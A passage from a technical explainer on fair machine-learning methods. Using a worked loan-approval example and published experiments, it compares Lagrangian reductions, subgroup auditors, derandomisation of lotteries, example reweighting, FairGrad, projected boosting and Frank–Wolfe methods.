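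The experiments used logistic regression and boosted decision trees as the underlying learners, with slacks from 0.001 to 0.1. One baseline, by Hardt and colleagues, adjusts a trained classifier's outputs. For demographic parity, the experiments also included two methods by Kamiran and Calders, one that reweights the training examples and one that changes the labels of examples near the decision boundary.

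On test data, the reduction matched or beat every method it was compared with, within statistical uncertainty. Adjusting the outputs made disparities indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with higher error than the reduction had at the same disparity. Reweighting gave efficient trade-offs but often left a substantial disparity. Relabelling often produced models with both higher error and higher disparity than an available alternative.

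Almost every method also removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the Dutch census data had the largest relative rise in error. The losses were much smaller than in the loan example, where closing the gap raises the error from 0 to 6%. One reason is probably that real classifiers already make many mistakes, so a model can often shift some of them between groups without making many more.

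Agarwal and colleagues gave every method the protected attribute as an input at decision time to keep the comparison even, so these experiments don't show how much accuracy the reduction would lose without the attribute.

### Getting a single model

A lender who wants one model instead of a lottery can still use the multipliers. Every model in the saddle point's lottery is a best reply to the saddle point's multipliers, so training once at those multipliers gives a model that is also a best reply. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) does this for problems with more than two possible decisions. It fixes the multipliers found by the game and minimises the weighted loss once more, though accuracy may drop or the model may slightly violate the constraints.

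The grid search of Agarwal and colleagues skips the game and tries many multipliers. For demographic parity with two groups, the lender needs to search over only one number instead of two multipliers. If δ_A and δ_B are the amounts added to the cost of approving someone in each group, the formula above gives p_A δ_A + p_B δ_B = 0, so δ_A determines δ_B. In round three, for example, 0.8 × 0.375 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.

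In the loan example, neither approach works well, because no single multiplier produces a model between the two in the lottery. Real applicants differ in more ways, so the best model usually changes in smaller steps as the multiplier moves. That probably explains why grid search did nearly as well as the full game on the test data.

### An auditor for overlapping subgroups

Constraints on one attribute at a time can hide large differences between combinations of attributes. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) imagine a population that splits evenly by race and, independently, by sex. A classifier approves all black men and white women, and no one else. Men, women, black people and white people each have a 50% approval rate, but black women and white men are always turned down.

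Constraining every combination of attributes quickly becomes unmanageable, because the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues updates a multiplier for each constraint in every round. A lender also cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set it misclassifies.

Kearns and colleagues therefore choose a structured family of subgroups, such as those that a linear rule on the protected attributes can pick out. They measure a subgroup's unfairness as its share of the data times the distance between its rate and the overall rate. (For false positive rates, the share counts only members whose true label is negative.) Under a limit of 0.005, the rate of a subgroup with a 10% share can differ from the overall rate by up to 5 points, but the rate of one with a 1% share can differ by up to 50, so small subgroups get very little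 protection.

The opponent in this game is an auditor. Each round, the auditor finds the subgroup with the largest unfairness and, if that unfairness exceeds the limit, puts the whole multiplier budget on that subgroup. The auditor now plays best responses, so the learner is the player who needs low regret.

The search is a weighted training problem. The auditor trains a model to predict the learner's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If this model does better than a constant guess, the people it marks as "approved", or the rest, form a subgroup with an unusual approval rate. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is essentially equivalent to this kind of learning. The learning problem is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple rules, so it's also hard to check whether a finished classifier is fair to every subgroup. But ordinary learning methods often do well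 on real data and can serve as auditors. Any subgroup they find does have a different rate, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

They give two algorithms. In one, the learner adds random noise to the accumulated costs before each reply, which guarantees low regret. For 1,994 examples, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 66 billion rounds. The other, which they used in their experiments, is fictitious play, where each player replies to the average of the other's past choices. Each round is much faster, but the guarantee holds only as the number of rounds goes to infinity.

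They ran it on records of 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime, using 18 protected attributes related mostly to race. Always predicting "low crime" is wrong about 30% of the time. The models they found ranged from one with 12% error and an unfairness of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no unfairness.

A follow-up by the same team, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tests on four datasets whether constraints on single attributes are enough to protect subgroups. They were nearly enough on the law school data, but on the other three datasets, models trained with the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues remained much less fair to subgroups than models trained with the auditor. Subgroup fairness sometimes added little error. On a dataset of student performance, training with the auditor removed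 all the unfairness the auditor could detect and raised error by about two points.

The team also checked the auditor against brute force. With only two protected attributes, they could measure 400 subgroups directly. The largest unfairness fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 over 1,301 rounds, so the auditor wasn't missing much in that case. But on the Adult data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. Both papers report results only on the training data, so their experiments don't test whether subgroup fairness carries over to new people.

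### Treating like people differently

All these algorithms return lotteries, which can give two identical people different decisions. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta, 2019) points out that a lottery can also give the same person different decisions on different occasions, which people can exploit. If a randomised filter stops 99% of spam, a spammer can send hundreds of copies of a message and expect some to get through. In the loan example, a defaulter in group B with a 3/7 chance of approval has an 81% chance of being approved at least once in three applications.

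*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that the lottery's mistakes fall on the unlucky rather than on the people whose cases were hardest to judge. Also, if a lender equalises error rates by deciding some cases at random in the group with fewer errors, that group is worse off and the other is no better off. This seems a strong objection to equalising errors by making good decisions worse, but a weaker one to lotteries in general. The lottery in the loan example leaves group A's decisions alone and gives loans to some people in group B who would otherwise get none.

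How much randomizing helps a classifier depends on how many people have identical features. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a small example where everyone in one group has the same features. A deterministic classifier must approve all of that group or none of it, so demographic parity forces it to do the same in the other group, and its error is 1/2. Approving people in the first group by coin toss lowers the error to 3/8. With more detailed features, a deterministic classifier can often come close to the approval rates of a randomized one by splitting people more finely.

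A lottery can also be defended as fair, because identical applicants have identical chances. Cotter and colleagues note that people often accept a lottery when they consider its mechanism fair. A fixed cut-off is not obviously fairer to similar people, since it gives opposite decisions to two applicants just on either side of it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) studies classifiers that draw the cut-off at random. If the draw spreads the cut-off widely enough, applicants with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances.

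A lender can also replace the lottery with fixed decisions. The simplest rule approves anyone whose chance of approval is above one half. In the loan example, this rejects all of group B's defaulters, whose chance is 3/7, and brings back the 30-point gap. Cotter and colleagues instead use a hash function, which turns each applicant's features into a fixed but random-looking number, and approve the applicant if the chance of approval is at least that number. The same application then always gets the same decision. On law school test data, replacing the lottery with the simple cut-off shifted their fairness measure by 0.11, while hashing shifted it by 0.03. On two other datasets, the cut-off did about as well as hashing.

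Hashing can't separate people with identical features, so all 140 of group B's defaulters would still get the same decision. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can also give two nearly identical people opposite decisions almost half the time, about as often as separate coin tosses would. Drawing one cut-off at random and using it for everybody avoids this, but a single draw can leave the groups' rates far from their targets. In the loan example, it would approve all of group B's defaulters or none. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which similar people tend to get the same cut-off and dissimilar people get different ones. The lender has to supply an agreed measure of which applicants are similar.

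*Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) uses the same game with one constraint per person instead of one per group. Each person's error rate, averaged over all the decisions, must be about the same as everyone else's. In settings such as online advertising or applications to many schools, each person faces many decisions, so luck in any one of them matters less. The average doesn't help someone who applies for only one mortgage.

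## Reweighting the training data

Instead of playing the constrained game, with its new example weights every round, a lender could choose one set of weights in advance and train once. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, proposed the standard formula for this, which they call reweighing. Every example in group a with label y gets the weight

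w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of the data that these examples would make up if group and label were independent, and the denominator is their actual share. In the loan example, repayers in group B would be 0.2 × 0.54 = 10.8% of applicants under independence but are only 6%, so each gets a weight of 1.8.

| | Applicants | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers in A | 480 | 0.90 | 432 |
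| Defaulters in A | 320 | 1.15 | 368 |
| Repayers in B | 60 | 1.80 | 108 |
| Defaulters in B | 140 | 0.657 | 92 |

The groups keep their total weights of 800 and 200, and the weighted repayment rate becomes 54% in both. Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on such data is likely to make fairer decisions.

### Why balanced labels can leave decisions unbalanced

In the loan example, reweighting has no effect. The perfect classifier makes no mistakes, so its loss is zero with any weights, and it still approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B.

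The weights do have an effect when repayment is uncertain, as it usually is for real applicants. Suppose the model is given each applicant's group. A repayer in group B now counts 1.80/0.657 = 2.74 times as much as a defaulter, so a well-fitted model multiplies the predicted odds of repayment by 2.74 for everyone in group B. In group A, it multiplies them by 0.78. For a lender who approves anyone with a predicted chance above 50%, this is equivalent to lowering the cut-off to 27% in group B and raising it to 56% in group A. The change in the approval gap depends on how many applicants lie between the old and new cut-offs. The weight formula does not include this number, which is zero in the loan example.

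*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) derives the same shift for logistic regression and measures its effects on simulated medical data. In one setting, simulated 3,000 times, a minority made up 20% of people, and 13.5% of its members had a condition, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighing only halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 points to 2.1. It also raised the share of the minority's true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The groups' miss rates did move closer together, but about three-quarters of that change came from the increase in the minority's rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gaps would see an improvement with no downside.

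The smaller group gets the larger shift because the overall rate lies close to the larger group's rate. This favours a small group with a low recorded rate, such as group B, and hurts a small group with a high one. Whether the shift does harm also depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may under-record in groups that they screen less often. Raising such a group's predicted risk may correct for the missing diagnoses.

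Kamiran and Calders also tried changing labels instead of weights. In the loan example, relabelling 48 of group B's defaulters as repayers and 48 of group A's repayers as defaulters would give the same 54% in both groups. They use a first model to choose the examples closest to the decision boundary. Another of their methods duplicates or drops borderline examples. On census income data, it cut the gap between men and women from 16.5 points to 3.3 for a decision tree, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Both methods gave better trade-offs than reweighing on this dataset, though relabelling did less well in later tests by Agarwal and colleagues. It makes sense that working on borderline examples helps, because those are the people whose decisions can change.

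### Weights by group size

Inverse-frequency weights give every group the same total weight. In the loan example, each member of group A would get a weight of 0.625 and each member of group B a weight of 2.5, so training would minimise ½L_A + ½L_B instead of 0.8L_A + 0.2L_B. The lender from earlier could choose errors of 5% in A and 30% in B, or 10% in A and 14% in B. The equally weighted average error is 17.5% for the first option and 12% for the second, so the lender now picks the second.

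These weights don't depend on the labels, so group B's weighted repayment rate stays at 30%. They can keep a large group from dominating the training loss, but they don't directly address a difference in approval rates.

Maheshwari and Perrot (2022), in *FairGrad*, included this kind of weighting in their tests on the Adult income data. They measured unfairness under equalized odds as the average distance between a group's error rate and the overall rate for people with the same label. For a linear model, the weights barely moved it, from 0.0453 to 0.0440. For a small neural network, they cut it from 0.0448 to 0.0102. A developer would have had trouble predicting either result from the weights alone. (Models that fit every training example are a separate problem, because weights can lose their effect on them altogether.)

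### Weights that respond to the model

FairGrad, the method that Maheshwari and Perrot propose, instead adjusts the weights throughout training. To equalise the groups' error rates, it repeats four steps:

1. Measure each group's advantage Fₐ, the overall error minus the group's error.
2. Add ηFₐ to the group's multiplier λₐ, where η is a step size.
3. Set the group's weight to wₐ = pₐ(1 + Σ_b λ_b) − λₐ, where pₐ is its share of the data.
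4. Update the model to reduce Σₐ wₐLₐ.

A group with below-average error loses weight and a group with above-average error gains it. The multipliers can be negative here because the constraints are equalities.

Group A's error is 5% and group B's is 30%, which makes the overall error 10%, so F_A is 0.05 and F_B is −0.20. At the step size of 0.01 that Maheshwari and Perrot recommend, each round moves 0.0017 of the total weight from group A to group B. Group B's weight starts at 0.2 and after 23 rounds passes 0.238, the point at which the lender's second option becomes the better one.

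FairGrad adds little work because it estimates the errors from predictions that training already computes. A pass through 200,000 tweets with a large language model took about 2% longer. But FairGrad returns a single model rather than a random choice among several, and Maheshwari and Perrot acknowledge that they have no formal duality guarantee.

On the Adult data with a linear model, FairGrad reduced unfairness under equalized odds from 0.0453 to 0.0051, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%. The exponentiated-gradient reduction had an unfairness of 0.0542 and an accuracy of 70.6%, both worse than with no constraint. These results are far from those Agarwal and colleagues reported, possibly because of the default settings used here. Maheshwari and Perrot found no method that was consistently best across all their datasets.

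### When a weight and a multiplier are the same thing

The clearest case is a ceiling on each group's loss, Lₐ ≤ c. The Lagrangian is then

Σₐ (pₐ + λₐ)Lₐ − c Σₐ λₐ

The last term doesn't depend on the model, so a multiplier of λₐ has exactly the same effect on training as a weight of 1 + λₐ/pₐ on every member of group a. A multiplier of 0.1 on group B's ceiling, for example, gives each of its members a weight of 1.5. This holds for any loss function. Conversely, any positive group weights, once scaled so that the smallest is 1, correspond to some set of multipliers. The inverse-frequency weights correspond to multipliers of 0.6 on group B's ceiling and 0 on group A's.

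Reweighing is also close to a fixed multiplier on the approval gap. Its cut-offs of 27% and 56% are nearly those that a multiplier of 0.095 would produce, but the loan example needs 0.2. Reweighing in effect takes its multiplier from the labels, and no step checks the resulting gap.

The correspondence with ordinary weights fails when a constraint produces a negative weight. If the lender limits L_B − L_A, a multiplier of λ gives each member of group A a weight of 1 − λ/0.8. When λ exceeds 0.8, this weight is negative and training rewards mistakes in group A.

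Maheshwari and Perrot prove that exact equality of errors sometimes requires negative weights. Suppose one model has errors of 5% in group A and 12% in group B, and the best model with equal errors has 15% in both. The first model is better for both groups, so it has the lower weighted error under any positive weights. The second has the lower weighted error only if group A's share of the total weight is below −0.43. Maheshwari and Perrot connect such cases to levelling down, where a method achieves equality by harming people. A developer who rules out negative weights avoids this, but can then do no more for the worst-off group than give it all the weight, which leads to minimising worst-group loss instead of equalising errors.

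For demographic parity, a negative weight is equivalent to a flipped label when training counts mistakes. In round three of the game, group B's defaulters had their labels flipped to "approve" with a weight of 0.5, which is equivalent to keeping "reject" with a weight of −0.5. This equivalence fails under the logistic loss, which has no upper limit, so with a negative weight, ever more confident mistakes keep lowering the weighted loss.

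### Weights derived from biased labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that changing labels may also be illegal, because a court could regard it as training on falsified data. They derive their own weights, which are always positive, from an assumption about how the labels became biased.

They suppose that the true labels satisfy the fairness constraint but nobody recorded them. Instead, someone who meant to be accurate, such as a hiring manager, recorded biased ones. Given the amount of bias, the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This is itself a constrained problem, and solving it with Lagrange multipliers gives

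P_true(y | x) ∝ P_recorded(y | x) × exp(Σₖ λₖcₖ(x, y))

where cₖ(x, y) is what giving label y to person x contributes to constraint k. For demographic parity with separate groups, the exponential multiplies the odds of a positive label by one factor per group. If group B's factor is 2.25, someone with a recorded 40% chance of being hired should have had 60%, and someone with 10% should have had 20%. Counting group B's positive examples 2.25 times as heavily as its negative ones makes this correction during training. Jiang and Nachum prove that, for any loss, the result is equivalent to training on the true labels, though some kinds of people may count for more than others.

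The factors are unknown, so the algorithm searches for them. It trains a model, raises λ for groups with too few positive decisions, recomputes the weights and retrains. The experiments repeat this 100 times. Reweighing also uses one factor per group, but computes it from the labels instead of adjusting it until the decisions balance.

On the Adult data, reweighting cut the demographic parity violation from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised test error from 14.2% to 16.5%. A Lagrangian method with a smoothed constraint had a violation of 0.020 and an error of 20.5%. Reweighting gave the lowest demographic parity violation on all five datasets, but it did not give the lowest violation for every other definition of fairness. The Lagrangian baseline used the same settings throughout, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

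Those tests measure error against the recorded labels, which the method assumes are wrong. Jiang and Nachum therefore ran another test where they knew the true labels. They relabeled 20% of a set of handwritten digits as "2", then trained models to predict "2" at its true rate of 10%.

| Training method | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.2% |
| Lagrangian method | 94.1% |
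| Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.2% |
| Ordinary training on the true labels | 97.9% |

This is good evidence that weights can undo label errors when the developer knows the correct rate. With hiring records, the developer has to assume that rate and can't confirm it from the data. The formula also can't help people whom the old process never accepted, because multiplying zero odds by any factor still gives zero.

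*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies a simpler bias, in which some of group B's positives are recorded as negatives. Giving more weight to group B's recorded positives, until both groups have the same fraction of positives, recovers the best classifier. An equal opportunity constraint also recovers it. An equalized odds constraint fails because the best classifier accepts the mislabelled people and so appears to make false positive errors only in group B.

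### Boosting with projected weights

Boosting builds a strong classifier from many weak ones, such as decision trees with a single split. AdaBoost, the best-known version, gives more weight each round to examples that the combined classifier gets wrong. A weak classifier's edge γ is the amount by which its weighted accuracy exceeds 50%, and AdaBoost's training error is at most exp(−2Σγ²), where the sum is over the rounds. Changing the weights to improve fairness usually invalidates the proof of this bound.

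Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, keep the proof intact with a method called FairProj. Each round goes as follows:

1. Compute AdaBoost's usual weights, q.
2. Find the weights w closest to q in KL divergence that meet a fairness constraint. For equal opportunity, the groups' shares of the total weight on positive examples may differ by at most ε.
3. Train the next weak classifier with w.
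4. Decide how much its vote counts from its error under q.

In the loan example, with equal starting weights, group A's repayers hold 48% of the total weight and group B's hold 6%. At ε = 0.25, the projection lowers each group A repayer's weight to 0.75, raises each group B repayer's weight to 1.80 and gives every defaulter a weight of 1.16.

The penalty for the projection is δ = √(KL(w‖q)/2), about 0.14 in this example. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a weak classifier's edge under q is at least its edge under w minus δ. A classifier with 70% weighted accuracy under the fair weights therefore keeps an edge of at least 0.06 under q. If the edge γ under w exceeds δ in every round, the training error is at most exp(−2Σ(γ − δ)²). The theorem limits how much the fair weights can slow the fall in training error, but Asiaee and Aryan say explicitly that it doesn't guarantee fair decisions.

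The bound can be very loose. On the Adult data at ε = 0.25, the average edge under w was 0.133 and the average δ was 0.326. The theorem's condition therefore failed, but the edge fell by only 0.002.

| Method on Adult | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 85.4% | 18.5 points | 100 |
| Reweighing | 85.3% | 11.5 points | 100 |
| FairProj, ε = 0.25 | 81.1% | 4.3 points | 10 |
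| FairProj, ε = 0.10 | 80.4% | 2.9 points | 4.8 |

FairProj stopped early because the weak classifiers trained on fair weights soon did no better than chance under q. AdaBoost always ran for 100 rounds, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fair weights from that of stopping early. On the COMPAS reoffending data, AdaBoost's own weights already met the constraint at ε = 0.25, so the projection changed nothing and the classifier kept a gap of 18.8 points.

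## Projection-free methods compared with Lagrangian ones

FairProj can project its example weights in every round because the set of allowed weights is simple to describe. Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. Projected gradient descent, for instance, takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result back into the set.

Some projections take almost no computation. To keep a number between 0 and 1, for example, an algorithm replaces 1.3 with 1 and −0.2 with 0. Lagrangian methods need only simple projections like this, because they project the multipliers rather than the model. If an update would take a multiplier from 0.05 to −0.15, the method sets it to 0.

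Projecting the model itself is much harder. Suppose a gradient step leaves a credit model with an approval gap of 12 points when the limit is 5. The lender would have to find the nearest parameters that bring the gap to 5 or less. This means solving another training problem on the whole dataset, with the same constraint as the original, after every step. The set of such parameters usually isn't convex either, so a search may miss the nearest point.

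Projection-free methods skip the projection step. The main one, which Frank and Wolfe published in 1956, only has to minimise linear functions over the allowed set.

### Confusion matrices instead of parameters

Frank–Wolfe requires a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Model parameters rarely form such a set, but the confusion matrices that classifiers can achieve do. A confusion matrix records how many people with each true label receive each decision. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (Narasimhan, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2022) treats learning as a search over this set, with one matrix per group for fairness problems.

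In the version of the loan example where the features reveal each applicant's group, group B's matrix looks like this:

| Classifier | Repayers approved | Repayers rejected | Defaulters approved | Defaulters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Approves everyone in B | 60 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| Lottery, 4/7 perfect and 3/7 approve everyone | 60 | 0 | 60 | 80 |

The lottery's row is the weighted average of the other two. The same holds for any two classifiers and any probabilities, so the matrices achievable with randomised classifiers form a convex set, whatever the type of model.

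The search space is also small. With two groups and two labels, there are only eight numbers to search over, however many parameters the classifier has. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (Alabi, 2019) gives the example of a neural network with 1,000 weights but only 20 group statistics.

The objective can be any smooth convex function ψ of the matrix, such as the H-mean loss, which is 1 minus the harmonic mean of the per-class accuracies. A classifier that is right about 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters has an average class accuracy of 50% but an H-mean loss of 0.82. Fixed penalties per example can't express this loss, because the increase in loss from misclassifying one more defaulter depends on how many the classifier already misclassifies.

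### Frank–Wolfe step by step

Starting from an achievable matrix C₀, each round t = 0, 1, 2, … goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient ∇ψ(Cₜ), which gives the rate at which the objective changes with each entry of the matrix.
2. Find the achievable matrix Sₜ that minimises the linear function ⟨∇ψ(Cₜ), S⟩, the sum of the entries of S, each multiplied by its rate.
3. Move part of the way there: Cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γₜ)Cₜ + γₜSₜ, with γₜ = 2/(t + 2).

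The gradient assigns a weight to each kind of decision, so step 2 is cost-sensitive classification, the same weighted training that the exponentiated-gradient reduction uses. Step 3 moves along the line between two achievable matrices, so the result is also achievable. In practice, the lender uses the new model with probability γₜ and the old lottery otherwise.

With this step size, the model from round t gets a final weight proportional to t + 1. After four rounds, the weights are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, so the early models, which came from a poor starting point, soon have little influence.

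Suppose the lender wants to minimise the error plus G², where G is the amount by which group A's approval rate exceeds group B's, or 0 if it doesn't. The slope of G² is 2G, so each linear problem has a multiplier of 2G on the approval gap. As before, the perfect classifier is best when the multiplier is below 0.2, and approving everyone in group B is best between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Round | Share of "everyone in B" model | A's rate minus B's | Objective | Multiplier 2G | Model added | Step |
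|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +30 points | 0.090 | 0.60 | Everyone in B | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −40 points | 0.140 | 0 | Perfect | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | +6.7 points | 0.051 | 0.13 | Perfect | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/6 | +18.3 points | 0.057 | 0.37 | Everyone in B | 2/5 |
| 4 | 1/2 | −5 points | 0.070 | 0 | Perfect | 1/3 |

The minimum of the objective is 0.050, at a share of 2/7. The objective doesn't fall in every round, but the steps shrink and the lottery converges. If the lender instead searched for the best step size in each round, the first step would land on 2/7, because the optimum lies on the line between these two models.

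Each round also gives an upper bound on how far the objective is above its minimum. Because ψ is convex, this gap is at most ⟨∇ψ(Cₜ), Cₜ − Sₜ⟩, the decrease that the linear approximation predicts. In round 2 the bound is 0.016, while the true gap is 0.001.

Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for smooth convex objectives, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the minimum grows in proportion to 1/ε. But the optimum in this example leaves a gap of 10 points, because G² is a penalty and doesn't limit how large the gap can be.

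### Splitting the achievable from the permitted

A limit is harder to impose. Even if the constraints are convex, so that the matrices they permit form a convex set, Frank–Wolfe would have to solve linear problems over the matrices that are both achievable and permitted. Solving each one means minimising a weighted error under a fairness constraint, which is no easier than solving the lender's original problem.

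In 2020, Tavker, Ramaswamy and Narasimhan, in *Consistent Plug-in Classifiers for Complex Objectives and Constraints*, found a way round this called split Frank–Wolfe. It keeps two matrices, an achievable one u and a permitted one v, and pushes them together by working on

ψ(u) + ψ(v) + w·(u − v) + (κ/2)‖u − v‖²

Here w is a list of multipliers, one for each entry of the matrix, and κ is a fixed penalty on disagreement. Each round goes as follows:

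1. Train a classifier at the prices that the gradient in u gives.
2. Solve the linear problem over the permitted matrices, a small convex problem that needs no data.
3. Move u and v part of the way towards the two answers.
4. Add a multiple of the remaining difference u − v to w.

After the last round, the method returns the classifier from the second half of the run for which u and v were closest.

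Suppose the lender tracks the approval gap as one entry, and u's gap is 10 points larger than v's. With a multiplier of 0.1 and κ = 2, this disagreement adds 0.1 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.30 to the weight on the gap. Because 0.30 is above 0.2, the next classifier approves everyone in group B.

Split Frank–Wolfe is therefore a Lagrangian method too, but its multipliers enforce agreement between the two matrices, while those in the usual Lagrangian methods enforce the fairness limits. One advantage is that the number of multipliers depends on the size of the matrix rather than the number of constraints, so a hundred overlapping constraints on the same eight entries need only eight multipliers.

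Frank–Wolfe can also search over the multipliers in a Lagrangian method. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) does this for principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions along which it varies most. The method looks for the direction that minimises the largest group loss, where a group's loss is the variation it would keep under its own best direction but loses under the shared one. The multipliers are group weights that add up to 1, so solving the linear problem means picking the group with the largest loss, and each round shifts weight towards that group. With two groups, the best weights lead to an optimal direction, but with more, a duality gap may remain, and the method then gives only a lower bound on the best possible loss.

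### Training runs, smoothness and tuning

The table compares how the number of linear problems grows as the tolerance ε shrinks, leaving out constant factors. K is the number of constraints, and d is the number of matrix entries.

| Method | Linear problems to solve | Needs a smooth objective |
|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe, no constraints | 1/ε | Yes |
| Split Frank–Wolfe | 1/ε² | Yes |
| COCO, an earlier Lagrangian reduction | 1/ε³ | Yes |
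| Gradient descent–ascent | K/ε² | No |
| Ellipsoid method | (d + K)² log((d + K)/ε) | No |

COCO, which Narasimhan published in 2018, is slow because each multiplier update includes a complete Frank–Wolfe run. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies its bound by 1,000, compared with 100 for split Frank–Wolfe. The improvement comes from removing this nesting, which other Lagrangian methods also do. Tavker and colleagues acknowledge that an idealised three-player Lagrangian game has the same rate as their method, and the bound for the exponentiated-gradient reduction also grows with the inverse square of its tolerance.

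Gradient descent–ascent updates a separate copy of the confusion matrix in small steps and uses multipliers to make the copy match the one the classifiers achieve. It projects only the copy and the multipliers. The ellipsoid method encloses the best multipliers in a shrinking region and is fast when the matrix is small.

These bounds allow for some error ρ in solving each linear problem. The error adds a term proportional to √ρ to the bound for split Frank–Wolfe, but only a term proportional to ρ to the bounds for gradient descent–ascent and the ellipsoid method. For ρ = 0.0001, these terms are 0.01 and 0.0001, again ignoring constants. Narasimhan and colleagues leave open whether the square root is a real weakness of the method or only the result of a loose proof.

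Smoothness matters most when the objective is the largest of several losses. Suppose one classifier has errors of 5% in group A and 30% in group B, another has 30% and 5%, and a third has 12% in both. The slope of the larger error depends only on the group that currently has the higher error. Each linear problem therefore returns the best classifier for one group alone, and Frank–Wolfe never trains the third classifier. At best, it chooses between the other two at random with equal probability, which gives an error of 17.5% in each group. A Lagrangian method can find the third classifier because it can give both groups positive weight. In a test by Narasimhan and colleagues on the largest error rate of any class, Frank–Wolfe settled on a worse classifier than the other two methods, even after many rounds. The constraints in split Frank–Wolfe don't have to be smooth, so it can handle a limit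 on the largest difference between groups.

Frank–Wolfe is traditionally attractive because every intermediate point satisfies the constraints, so a user can stop at any time. Here, each intermediate matrix u is only guaranteed to belong to a real classifier, and that classifier may break the fairness limit until u and v agree. A Lagrangian method's intermediate models can break it too.

Plain Frank–Wolfe has no step size to tune, since 2/(t + 2) works for every problem. The split version does have settings to choose, but its results seem not to depend much on them. Tavker and colleagues tried six step sizes from 0.0001 to 10 on one task and one dataset, the COMPAS reoffending data. Split Frank–Wolfe reached a nearly best objective with almost no constraint violation on the training data at all six step sizes, while COCO did so at two and a practical version of the three-player game at three.

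### What the experiments favour

Tavker and colleagues also compared the methods on five datasets. In one task, they minimised the Q-mean loss, which is the root mean square of the per-class error rates, and limited the demographic parity gap to 5 points. The table shows the test loss and, in brackets, how far the gap exceeded the limit.

| Dataset | COCO | Three-player game | Split Frank–Wolfe |
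|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.31 (0) | 0.18 (0) | 0.18 (0) |
| COMPAS | 0.35 (3 points) | 0.33 (0) | 0.32 (0) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.30 (1 point) | 0.24 (5 points) | 0.22 (3 points) |
| Credit card default | 0.35 (0) | 0.36 (0) | 0.33 (0) |
| Law school | 0.35 (16 points) | 0.24 (3 points) | 0.25 (2 points) |

Split Frank–Wolfe matched or beat the three-player game on four datasets, usually by a small margin. COCO did better than split Frank–Wolfe in an equal opportunity task on the law school data, with a lower loss (0.23 against 0.26) and no violation, while split Frank–Wolfe exceeded the limit by 3 points. In the same task, split Frank–Wolfe removed all training violations on every dataset, often within 100 linear problems. COCO still had violations on two datasets after 2,000 problems, though it converged faster on Adult.

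The later study by Narasimhan and colleagues is less favourable to split Frank–Wolfe. For constrained problems, they found that gradient descent–ascent converged fastest, except on a dataset with few classes, where the ellipsoid method was faster. They recommend Frank–Wolfe only for smooth objectives without constraints, and this advice is more convincing because they include all three inventors of split Frank–Wolfe. On those unconstrained problems, Frank–Wolfe does better when only a few training runs are possible. After 20 linear problems on a 12-class dataset, its H-mean loss was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the ellipsoid method and 0.89 for gradient descent–ascent. These results make a Lagrangian method the better default for a lender that has to meet a fairness limit.

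Most of these experiments solved the linear problems by training one model to predict probabilities, then reusing it in every round and changing only the cut-offs. Each round then takes very little computation, but the cut-offs depend on the applicant's group, so the lender needs the protected attribute at decision time. Retraining with weights avoids that requirement, with mixed effects on accuracy. In tests without fairness constraints, retraining cut Frank–Wolfe's H-mean loss from 0.13 to 0.08 on one dataset but raised it from 0.13 to 0.25 on another, where the retrained models overfitted.

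### Neural networks and mixtures of whole models

Projection-free methods such as Frank–Wolfe do not work directly on the parameters of a neural network. For example, suppose a tiny network computes a × max(0, bx), and its output at x = 1 must not exceed 1. The parameters a = 1, b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 both meet this limit, but their average, a = 1.5, b = 0.75, gives an output of 1.125 and breaks it. Frank–Wolfe averages points in every round, so in parameter space it can leave the allowed set even when both points are inside. The linear problem over that set is also intractable in general.

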